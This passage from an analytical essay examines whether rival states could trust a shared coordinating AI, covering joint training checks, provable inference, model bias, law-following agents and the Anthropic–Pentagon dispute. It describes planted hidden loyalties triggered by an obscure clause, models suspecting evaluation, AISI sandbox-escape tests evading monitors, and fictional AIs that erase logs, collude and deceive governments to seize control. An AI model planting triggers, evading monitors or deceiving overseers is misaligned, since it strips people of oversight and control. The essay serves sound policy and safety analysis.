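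Yudkowsky saw this difficulty himself. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it before the AI acted. But he pointed out that an American from 1800, shown the year 2000, might have been horrified by interracial marriage and rejected a better world. A horrified judge could not tell whether the AI had made a terrible mistake or people had improved. He left open whether such a judge would be necessary.

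Yudkowsky thought nobody should believe a human politician who claims to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protests. He added that different precautions apply to an AI, which might predict Fred far better than any politician. Fred would still have to take the AI's accuracy on trust, and so would a parliament that an AI overruled on the grounds that its voters would eventually agree.

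## Could rival countries trust the same system?

Even if Norland and Estmark agreed on a rule for combining their aims, neither would want to submit to an AI system that might secretly work for the other. Each would need evidence that the developers trained the system to serve the agreed aims, that the copy deciding cases is the one both governments approved, and that nobody has a hidden way to steer it.

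An operator could run exactly the approved model, and that model could still pursue aims nobody intended. The operator could also have a good model but use a different one to produce the answers. Existing tools are much better at verifying which model is running than at predicting how it will use power.

### Training it together

In joint training, both countries would approve a written statement of aims, the training data and the code. Each would record a cryptographic fingerprint of these files, which is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the files. Engineers from both countries would train the model in a shared data centre and save its state at regular intervals. Afterwards, either country could start from one saved state, repeat the next stretch of training on its own chips, and compare the result with the next saved state.

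Repeating all the training would double the cost, so the countries would probably repeat a random sample. Suppose they divide the training into 1,000 stretches and repeat 50 of them. If Norland's engineers had to interfere with 20 stretches to bias the model, Estmark would have almost a two in three chance of catching at least one. If they needed only one stretch, its chance would be 5 percent. Even without interference, a repeat may differ slightly from the original because chips round numbers differently, and a careful cheat could hide changes within that margin.

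Even if Norland and Estmark train the system honestly and know exactly how they did it, they may not know what aims it learned. Engineers choose the training examples and the scoring method, but they do not write the model's aims directly, and two models with the same scores may have learned different things. If the trainers reward rulings that both governments accept, the model might learn to be fair, or it might learn to write rulings whose unfairness is hard to spot.

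Rival countries would also be tempted to save money by starting from an existing model. In that case, one of them, or a company based in one of them, would have done most of the training alone.

### Hidden loyalties

A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has secretly trained it to favour a particular person or country. The loyalty may appear only on a cue. For example, Norland's engineers could add training cases in which any dispute that cites a certain obscure clause ends in Norland's favour. The system would then rule fairly, including in tests, until one of Norland's lawyers cited the clause.

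Random testing would almost never find such a cue. If it were a string of 12 letters, trying every possible string at a million a second would take about 3,000 years. Inspectors would do better to search the training data for odd patterns, or to study the model's internal calculations for signs of a concealed rule. Finding nothing would give them some reassurance, but a skilled saboteur would have planned for these searches.

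Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's assessment of its own models, rates the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" as low. A company can rely partly on knowing its own staff, but Estmark would have to assume that some of Norland's engineers were under orders to cheat.

Giving both countries the full model would make inspection easier, but it would also create another way to steer the system. Each government could search for wording that makes rulings more favorable to it and keep what it found secret. If Norland did this, it would have hidden influence without having planted anything in the system.

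### Letting inspectors in

The closest existing practice to shared inspection is the access some AI companies give outside evaluators. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers go faster.

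METR handled this about as well as an inspector could, by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but its readers still have to take much of its judgment on trust. Estmark's parliament would be in the same position if its inspectors saw everything in Norland's data centre but could repeat little of it at home. Norland would have military as well as commercial reasons for redaction.

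A jointly owned system would reduce this problem, since neither country would be showing the other its private property. The problem would return if the system depended on one country's chips, software or earlier models.

### Proving which model is running

A company that offers a model over the internet can secretly substitute a cheaper one, and an attacker can tamper with the replies in transit. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users cannot reliably detect this from the output. It describes cryptographic proofs that would let them check, and suggests that these could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

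The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that ties the provider to one exact set of model weights without revealing them. With each reply, it supplies a proof that those weights produced that reply. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof. Estmark's inspectors could approve a model, record its commitment, and reject any ruling without a matching proof.

Anthropic and its academic and industry partners have built a working prototype called FlashProve. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it handles about 110 tokens (word fragments) a second on one high-end chip, so a ruling of 10,000 tokens would take about a minute and a half. Checking the proof for a reply of about 1,000 tokens takes 17 seconds. But each chip does only about 1/72 of the work it could do without proofs, and about 1/94 at the heaviest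 load tested.

An arbiter that issued a few hundred rulings a year could easily afford to prove every ruling. Proving every reply would be too expensive for an enforcer that read millions of documents a day, but it might prove a random sample. Proving one reply in a hundred would add roughly 70 percent to the computing bill. The operator would have to record every reply before learning which ones the inspectors would pick, and a single false reply would still have a 99 percent chance of going undetected.

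The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol works. But it does not promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code match. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand. The code is public, so Estmark could assign its own experts to do this.

A ruling can also be wrong even when its proof is valid. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, the model that followed the law in 75 percent of Posner and Saran's car accident cases. FlashProve would have certified its wrong decisions as well as its right ones. If Norland had doctored the accident record before the system read it, the proof would show only that the approved model had produced the ruling from that record.

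### Do models favour their makers' politics?

A model might also lean towards the country where it was made, even if nobody planned a hidden loyalty. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked a range of popular models, in the six official languages of the United Nations, to describe many politically prominent people, and analysed the moral judgments in the answers.

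Models from different regions assessed these people differently, and the same model's assessments changed with the language used. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, while Chinese models split into internationally and domestically focused groups. Buyl and colleagues conclude that a model's stance appears to reflect its maker's worldview. The effect of language may matter more for a shared system, because Norland and Estmark could ask it the same question in their own languages and get different answers.

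*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models in Chinese and English on the sovereignty of Taiwan, which governs itself but which China claims. Fifteen were inconsistent between the two languages.

| Model | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |

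The last three models are Chinese, and all did worse in English than in Chinese. The study takes this as a sign of deliberate tuning to promote Beijing's position abroad, because bias picked up from Chinese websites should be stronger in Chinese. That is plausible for DeepSeek, but Qwen and Kimi each show a gap of only one point. The scoring is also political, since a model loses points for repeating Beijing's position. China's government would mark the same answers differently, so no score on this test could convince both sides that a model was neutral.

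The evidence on broader values suggests the opposite. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two standard surveys of moral and social values and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. Every model answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, changed the answers only slightly.

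These results are compatible, because a Chinese model may pick up general attitudes from training text that leans American, and its developer may then adjust the model's answers on a few sensitive subjects. If so, an arbiter could be biased towards one country on territory and towards another on family law, and a single overall measure of bias would miss both.

A model's instructions can matter as well as its origin. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) had models choose between rival national accounts of the same events. In one set of French-language tests, the models were told to answer as a "Chinese patriot". Russia's GigaChat-Max, China's Qwen 2.5 and two American models all chose China's account over Britain's in at least 84 percent of cases. Adding an instruction to avoid bias changed nothing for three of the models and lowered Llama 4 Maverick's rate from 84 to 74 percent. A few words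 from the operator could therefore undo a careful choice of model, so Estmark would have to inspect the instructions that the running copy receives.

Developers can prepare a model for obvious questions about Taiwan, so a good test has to be less direct. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) turned Chinese news stories into open questions and rated the answers for propaganda. Norland and Estmark could also give the system hundreds of invented disputes, then swap the two countries' names and run them again. If the rulings changed with the names, the system would be favouring one side. This would catch ordinary bias in legal decisions, which these studies of opinions did not measure, but it could still miss a bias that appears only in response to a particular cue.

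### How well can anyone test its aims?

Alignment tests are meant to show whether a model will pursue the aims its developers intended, even when nobody is checking. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that the field has no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not yet make structured safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

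In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

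The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reasoning does not offer reassurance about a coordinating AI, because it relies on limited ability, and a coordinating AI is supposed to be able enough to police governments.

Inspectors also learn less from a test if the model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that in a pre-release test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs. A model may consider this without believing it, and one that does suspect a test may behave the same outside it, but inspectors cannot assume that it will.

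Suppose Estmark thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system is treacherous and behaves well only when it suspects a test. If such a system suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs and misbehaves in the rest, one clean run lowers Estmark's estimate only to about 9.6 percent. Fifty clean runs would lower it to about 1.4 percent if the runs were independent. If the same clue revealed all fifty as tests, the estimate would stay at about 9.6 percent.

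Governments could also monitor the system while it runs. In another AISI experiment, a monitoring program checked the actions of models that tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all of the most complicated escapes.

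AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "Alignment is not solved". In the underlying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that let humans monitor AI are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Two governments that approved a system this year could not assume that the same checks would work on its successor.

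### Consensus-1

In two fictional scenarios, a treaty enforcer passes some of these checks and still betrays people. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the earlier one, *AI 2027*, as a forecast with two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown".

In the race ending, the leading American and Chinese AIs both secretly pursue aims of their own. They help their governments make peace, and together they design a new AI, Consensus-1, to keep the peace. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs that designed it, though the governments believe it will serve both countries. Once it controls enough of the world's robots and weapons, it kills everyone.

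The later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), reuses the name for a different plot with three main AIs. Agent-4, from an American company, and Deep-2, from a Chinese one, are misaligned. Elara-3, from a second American company, is aligned and becomes the US government's main system.

Early in the story, American officials order Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other's alignment. The two run hundreds of tests in a week, but Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it casts suspicion on Elara-3. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The White House shuts Agent-4 down as "more likely than not to be misaligned". Meanwhile, an earlier version of Deep-2 is quietly misleading Chinese experts, who lean towards thinking Agent-4 is the better aligned of the two.

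Agent-4, which has already escaped, spreads copies of itself online and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen accept. Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain control of weapons and stir up hostility to the United States until Iran attacks an American company's data centre and nuclear powers threaten war. The two AIs then secretly propose a settlement to Elara-3. Deep-2 would receive half of the resources of space and Agent-4 a quarter, while Elara-3 would manage the last quarter for the United States and its allies.

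Governments sign a public treaty to control AI, and the three AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce it. Consensus-1 will run on new chips that can run nothing else. Factories need most of a year to make enough of them, so governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power in the meantime. Elara-3 tells the White House everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments about the treaty but not about the division of space, which the three AIs have also built into Consensus-1's goals.

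By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips and faithfully enforces the secret deal. China's rulers learn too late that Deep-2 betrayed them, and they fall from power. Other countries join a world government led by the United States. Humanity settles the galaxies but has permanently lost three quarters of space.

In this scenario, the chips could run only Consensus-1, so an inspector who asked which model was running would have received a true answer. The failure came earlier, when governments let their AIs write Consensus-1's goals and relied on the same AIs to explain them. The scenario gives three reasons why leaders accept the deal: they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, the AIs are intelligent enough to trick them easily, and they see few alternatives except war. Joint design would protect Norland and Estmark only if people on each side understood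 what their own AI had agreed to.

Neither story is evidence that AIs would behave this way, because the writers decided what happened. Kokotajlo found the later story's sequence of events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", although similar things often happen in the exercises his group runs. That story's author first tried endings without Consensus-1 or with a fairer version of it, ran into problems with both, and does not know whether this reflects a lack of imagination or something real about the world.

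### Trusting it more than each other

A proponent can reply that this standard is too high, because each state only needs to trust the system more than it trusts its rival. Norland and Estmark do not trust each other, and they already live with that risk.

This argument is partly right. States already rely on treaties and inspectors that might fail, and refusing every imperfect system could leave them in a race that is more dangerous than the system would be. But Norland's decision should depend on how it would fare without the system and how much it would lose if the system acted against it, rather than on whether it trusts the system more than it trusts Estmark. Norland can distrust Estmark completely and still be fairly safe, because it has its own army and courts.

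In the earlier game, which used invented payoffs, each state gets 1 if both race and 3 if both hold back. Suppose an honest system secures the 3. If a corrupt one would leave Norland with 0, Norland gains on average from joining as long as it thinks the system is more than about 33 percent likely to be honest. If a corrupt system would leave it with −10, it needs to be about 85 percent confident, and with −100, about 98 percent. Present tests might justify 33 percent confidence, but it is hard to see how they could justify 98 percent.

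How much a country risks depends mainly on the system's role. Norland can drop an adviser when it catches a mistake, so a corrupt one may do only limited damage. An enforcer that could disable Norland's defences might leave it no chance to recover. Estmark would have to judge the risk for itself, and both governments would need enough confidence in the system.

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Agent-4 gives a version of this reply. It concedes to foreign leaders that they have reason not to trust it completely, tells them to trust the United States even less, and promises that they can switch it off. Its point about American ambitions is not absurd, and it persuades some leaders to accept the offer. But the comparison with the United States gives them no information about Agent-4's own aims.

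Distrust of a rival also carries over to anything the rival helped to build. If Norland thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Estmark's engineers planted a hidden loyalty to Estmark in the system, it can be at most 70 percent confident in the system, no matter how little it trusts Estmark's promises.

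## How could it bind a government?

A coordinating AI's power over the government of Norland or Estmark depends on who, or what, would carry out its rulings. Both countries have police, courts and armies, while the AI has only what states or companies give it.

### From a rule to a consequence

Suppose the two countries agree by treaty to test all very large AI models for dangerous abilities before putting them into wide use. Someone then has to observe what each country does, decide whether it broke the rule, issue a ruling and impose a consequence.

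| Step | What an AI system could do | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Observe conduct | Compare declarations, satellite images and power use for thousands of sites | Officials who install the sensors and let inspectors in |
| Find a breach | Notice that a data centre did more computing than its owner declared | People who answer its questions, and a decision about how much doubt to accept |
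| Issue a ruling | Write a reasoned decision within minutes | A treaty that makes the decision binding |
| Impose a consequence | Withhold software, data or licences that it controls | Banks, customs officers and, in the last resort, soldiers |

The first three steps mostly involve handling information, which AI does well. The last step requires someone to take something away from a state that wants to keep it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, does not have that power. It mainly refers apparent breaches to the UN Security Council (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025), where a permanent member can veto the response.

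The system could act without officials only where it controlled a machine directly. If it ran the payment network that both countries used, it could cut Estmark off without asking a bank, but Estmark would first have to join a network that allowed this.

### Six ways to check on a state

Baker and colleagues deal with rules on AI models and the data and code behind them, in projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Each state would declare its large data centres and what it did with them. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

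- The state trained and ran its models as it declared.
- The models meet the treaty's requirements, such as passing a safety test.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The state has no hidden data centres.

Baker and colleagues find six largely independent ways to do this, each of which could in principle cover all four points.

| Approach | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
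| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep signed records of their work | Whoever designs, makes or houses the chips may tamper with them |
| Network taps | Separate devices log a sample of the data passing between chips | The devices could also spy on the state or sabotage it |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers repeat some of the declared work | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
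| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations in confidence | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the others | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The value of having six approaches depends on how independent they are. Suppose each had a 40 percent chance of exposing a hidden data centre. Six independent approaches would expose it about 95 percent of the time. But if a dishonest chip supplier could defeat all three technical methods, and a loyal workforce could defeat all three that depend on people, the six would work like two independent approaches and expose it only 64 percent of the time.

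A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 20 percent of hidden sites, it will build a hidden site.

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying need little new technology. It will probably remain possible to evade the technical methods until engineers solve a long list of problems. One is secrecy, since no state will show a rival its best model. Baker and colleagues suggest running the tests on computers that both sides have secured, which would reveal little more than a pass or a fail.

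Some findings will be ambiguous. If Estmark's data centre used more power than its declared work required, the cause could be a secret training run or a faulty cooling system. The inspectors could ask for an explanation, then demand a closer inspection, then demand a temporary pause. An AI system could recommend any of these steps, but each would require Estmark's cooperation.

The methods would also miss a dangerous project that needed only a few chips, and more projects will fit that description as chips and algorithms improve. A state can also obey a technical rule and still defeat its purpose, for example by training a model just below the size limit that is as dangerous as one above it. Power meters would not reveal that Estmark had concealed an accident record, though a whistleblower might.

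Better detection deters a state only if a penalty follows. Baker and colleagues list the usual penalties, including sanctions, export controls and, at the extreme, cyber or military attacks. All of them depend on other governments being willing to act.

### Chips that refuse to work

One way around unwilling governments is to build the penalty into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, proposes AI chips that would enforce agreed rules on their own use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the parts. A small "guarantee processor" checks the chip's work against the rules, an interlock controls the data going in and out of the chip, and a secure enclosure protects the device from tampering. The guarantees are flexible because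 the rules can change after the chip leaves the factory.

Such a device could check how much computation was used to train a model, which code and data produced it, or whether it passed a required test. Baker and colleagues describe a related design in which a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a signed message confirming that its owner is complying. A hidden data centre full of these chips would soon be useless, even if inspectors never found it.

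Whoever can sign the chip's software can change the rules. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with software that carries an approved signature, usually the manufacturer's. If the manufacturer were in Norland, Norland's government could order it to sign a rule that crippled Estmark's data centres.

Baker and colleagues therefore favour requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If Norland and Estmark both had to sign, either could block a new rule or an urgent security repair. If a dozen states decided by majority, the repair would go ahead, but Estmark's chips might also start enforcing a rule Estmark had voted against.

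A milder design would let Estmark license its own chips while inspectors watched. The inspectors would learn of any chips that Estmark secretly switched on, but they could not switch them off. Violations would be much harder to hide, and governments would decide how to respond.

Hardware security has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip with a high official certification. Manufacturers can rarely repair a flaw in the hardware itself once they have sold the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million advanced chips, roughly the number Nvidia shipped for data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

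Older chips without the device would leave another gap, and so would a factory that secretly made unrestricted chips. Even chips that worked perfectly would reliably enforce whatever rules they were given, including bad ones, as the chips that ran the fictional Consensus-1 did.

This kind of enforcement controls computing and very little else that a government does. Locking chips cannot free a prisoner, reopen a newspaper or withdraw soldiers from across a border. A coordinating AI could shut down Estmark's data centres until the government complied with an unrelated ruling, and this threat would grow as Estmark's hospitals, banks and army came to rely on AI. But a shutdown would hurt people who had no part in the violation, and the threat of one would give every state a strong reason to make its own chips.

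### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

AI systems that do a government's work could also limit it from within. In the law review article *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to refuse illegal actions. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this includes illegal actions that would serve the people the agent works for. The proposal builds on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A human agent who breaks the law on an employer's orders is still responsible, and the law tries to stop employers from profiting by having others break it for them.

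The main gain for constitutional government is protection against coups. A president of Norland who lost an election and tried to stay would need thousands of people to arrest rivals, block news sites and guard ministries. Some of them would probably refuse, and the president could not be sure in advance how many. If obedient AI agents did these jobs, a few officials could carry out the coup without those people. Officials could not use the agents this way if the agents refused unlawful orders.

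AI agents that refuse illegal orders would constrain a president differently from soldiers who refuse them. Soldiers refuse for many reasons and at different moments, whereas thousands of copies of one AI model would tend to make the same decision. That is an advantage when an order is plainly illegal, because all of them would refuse it. In a doubtful case, a single misreading could halt the whole government or put all of it at the president's service. A president who could retrain the agents, or buy others without the restriction, would not need to persuade any of them.

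Coups also tend to come with legal justifications. Norland's president might declare an emergency, cite a clause in the constitution and produce a supporting opinion from the attorney general. Someone has to decide whether the order is lawful.

If the agents accept the government's own legal advice, they offer almost no protection. If they follow the courts, they protect the constitution only until the president packs the courts, and a court may take weeks to rule when the agents need an answer within minutes. If they rely on their own reading of the constitution, the company that trained them has in effect set up a second constitutional court.

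AI agents built to follow the law could also consult the coordinating AI about what the law requires. Its rulings would then take effect in every ministry that used such agents. This may be the most effective way for a coordinating AI to bind a government, because the AI would need no soldiers of its own. The arrangement would also be easy to overlook, since a parliament might approve "law-following" software without noticing that the law now included the coordinating AI's rulings.

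Existing law may also be a poor guide for machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at an AI system's speed and scale. A police officer may lawfully note the number plate of a passing car. An AI agent that noted every plate on every street could reconstruct most people's movements, possibly without breaking any law. Many offences also depend on what a person intended, and it is unclear how to apply that test to an AI.

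### One layer of code above another

A government that works through software could also have a constitution in its code. *Algorithmic Constitutionalism* (Perez and Wimer, 2023) proposes a system with two levels. The lower level does the daily work. The upper level monitors that work, can correct it, and holds the core principles, which the lower level cannot rewrite. This protection of the principles resembles the entrenchment found in most written constitutions.

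Perez and Wimer designed this for online platforms, not for states. They imagine Facebook under the full control of an extremely capable AI. Facebook once gave influential users and business partners extra human review before it removed their posts. If the lower level had created that privilege to attract traffic, the upper level could have detected that the privilege broke Facebook's own standards and reversed it.

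Perez and Wimer would not let the upper level make such corrections on its own judgment, because people disagree about values. It would have to follow a fixed deliberation procedure that includes input from outside the system. In a ministry, for example, the lower level might draft a decision to cut off a region's benefits, and the upper level might hold it back until a parliamentary committee had considered it.

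The designers acknowledge a weakness in the system. It has to check and process the outside input before using it, which gives the AI some control over the procedure that is supposed to control it. A committee would have little control over an AI that could reject its vote as invalid. In a state, the design would also depend on the government leaving the upper level alone. A minister who could order engineers to replace both levels would be no more bound by them than Regina, the imaginary queen, was by an exception she could repeal at will.

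### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The nearest real case is a contract dispute. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

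In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On February 24, 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He threatened that if it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

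Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the dispute was mainly about who sets the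 limits.

The courts have reached different results under two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California ruled largely for Anthropic, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. The law in her case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. The day after the formal designation, a senior defence official had written to Amodei about their draft contract, saying "we are very close here". But Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier.

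On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that this law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that motives did not matter. It also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

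Judge Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and did not cover a supplier that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing. MeriTalk reports that, for now, defence contractors may not use Claude in Pentagon work but may use it elsewhere, and other agencies can still work with Anthropic.

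Anthropic's limits on the military's use of Claude were weak. Judge Lin found that they existed only in the contract. The company could not see how the military used Claude, and could not alter a model or shut it down once the military had it. The appeals court replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. By that reasoning, a company that trained its agents to refuse unlawful orders might also count as a supply chain risk, because it too would be designing a product not to function in some cases.

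### The company's rules and the government's

A company can argue that it may refuse to sell its product for a particular use, just as it may refuse a customer. It knows better than the buyer where its model fails. Anthropic's refusal also left the military free to act, because there were other suppliers. Hegseth said the department had many to choose from, none of which had raised such concerns. If the government can punish a refusal by cutting a company off from other customers, as Hegseth's original order tried to do, a supplier's right to refuse gives it little protection.

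The government replies that voters elect the president and Congress, not Anthropic. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche said that authority over the military belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". According to a senior official, Anthropic had proposed that the military call the company in real time when it needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer who had to call during an operation would reasonably feel that a private company was part of the chain of command. Congress could instead set the limits on surveillance and weapons, since it can apply them to every supplier and change them later.

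Both arguments have merit, and which is stronger depends on how easily the government can switch suppliers. If there are several good suppliers, one company's refusal is a business decision that delays the government and costs it money. If there were only one supplier, or if all of them imposed the same limits, the refusal would work like a law that no legislature had passed. The government has a weaker objection to delay than to having no alternative, but neither objection gives it a right to retaliate against a critic.

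A coordinating AI could enforce common rules only if Estmark could not easily replace it with a more compliant system. The company's argument, that a supplier is free to choose its customers, would therefore not be enough to justify the AI's authority. The most obvious justification would be that Estmark's own institutions had agreed to be bound.

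## May a state lawfully hand over this power?

Estmark's parliament could agree to be bound by a coordinating AI only as far as Estmark's constitution allowed, because a parliament holds its powers under a constitution. Most constitutions let parliament delegate some of its powers, but usually not the power to decide how far those powers reach. For example, Norland's parliament might let an arbiter settle disputes about AI accident records, but it could not let the arbiter choose which other subjects to rule on, because the arbiter could then extend its authority to every other subject.

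Simoncini traces such limits to two waves of constitution-making in continental Europe. The first, which began in the late eighteenth century, moved absolute power from kings to states and their parliaments. In the second, after the dictatorships of the early twentieth century, countries adopted constitutions that rank above ordinary laws and that courts can enforce against a majority. Simoncini doubts that these constitutions can restrain power that works through technology, but they determine whether a government can validly sign a treaty that creates such power.

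### Lending power in Europe

In 1962 Italy nationalised its electricity industry. Flaminio Costa, a shareholder in one of the affected companies, went to court in Milan over an electricity bill. He argued that the nationalisation broke the treaty that created the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. When the Milan judge referred the question to the European Court of Justice, the Italian government called the referral "absolutely inadmissible", arguing that an Italian judge had only to apply Italian law.

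The Court of Justice disagreed in *Flaminio Costa v ENEL* (1964). It held that the member states had created a body of law that binds both them and their citizens, and that this entailed "a permanent limitation of their sovereign rights". A state could not override that law with a later law of its own, "however framed", because any member could then escape an obligation by passing a new statute. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, this primacy is a cornerstone of EU law, although the treaty does not mention it.

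Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) looked at the same relationship from the national side when members of parliament and others challenged the Treaty of Lisbon, which extended the EU's powers. It let Germany ratify the treaty, but only after parliament had secured a stronger say in later changes. It also set limits on any transfer of power:

- Germany may not transfer *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the power of a body to decide on its own powers.
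- Each transfer must have limits and must in principle be revocable, so neither the EU nor its other members may stop a country from leaving.
- Parliament may not grant a "blanket empowerment" to exercise public authority.
- No transfer may damage Germany's constitutional identity, meaning the core principles, such as democracy and human dignity, that its constitution protects even from amendment.

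"Permanent" and "revocable" can be reconciled, because a member cannot reject one European rule and keep the rest, but it can leave the EU altogether, as the United Kingdom did. The two courts still disagree about the source of the EU's authority. The European court treats the treaty as an independent source of law, while the German court calls the member states "masters of the Treaties" and reserves the right to check whether the EU has exceeded its powers. Norland and Estmark could end up in the same position, with a treaty that makes the AI's rulings supreme even though both national constitutions accept them only conditionally.

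The German judges did not expect the limits to be exact. They accepted that international institutions tend to enlarge their own role, and that a law approving a treaty can only outline a programme. An arbiter could therefore interpret its mandate. The International Court of Justice does this when it settles disputes over its own jurisdiction, as its statute allows, but it is applying limits that states wrote. An AI arbiter for "accident records" would be interpreting its mandate if it decided that the phrase covered early drafts, but it would be giving itself a new power if it decided that it could also set safety rules for power grids. Many real cases would fall between these two.

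### Treaties and rights in the United States

Clarice Covert killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at a base in England. Under an agreement between the United States and Britain, an American military court tried her without the jury a civilian court would have had to provide. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the US Supreme Court held that the trial was unconstitutional. Four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free Congress or the president from the limits in the Constitution. Two others agreed only for crimes that carried the death penalty, so the broad statement lacked a majority. It has still become the standard authority on the point.

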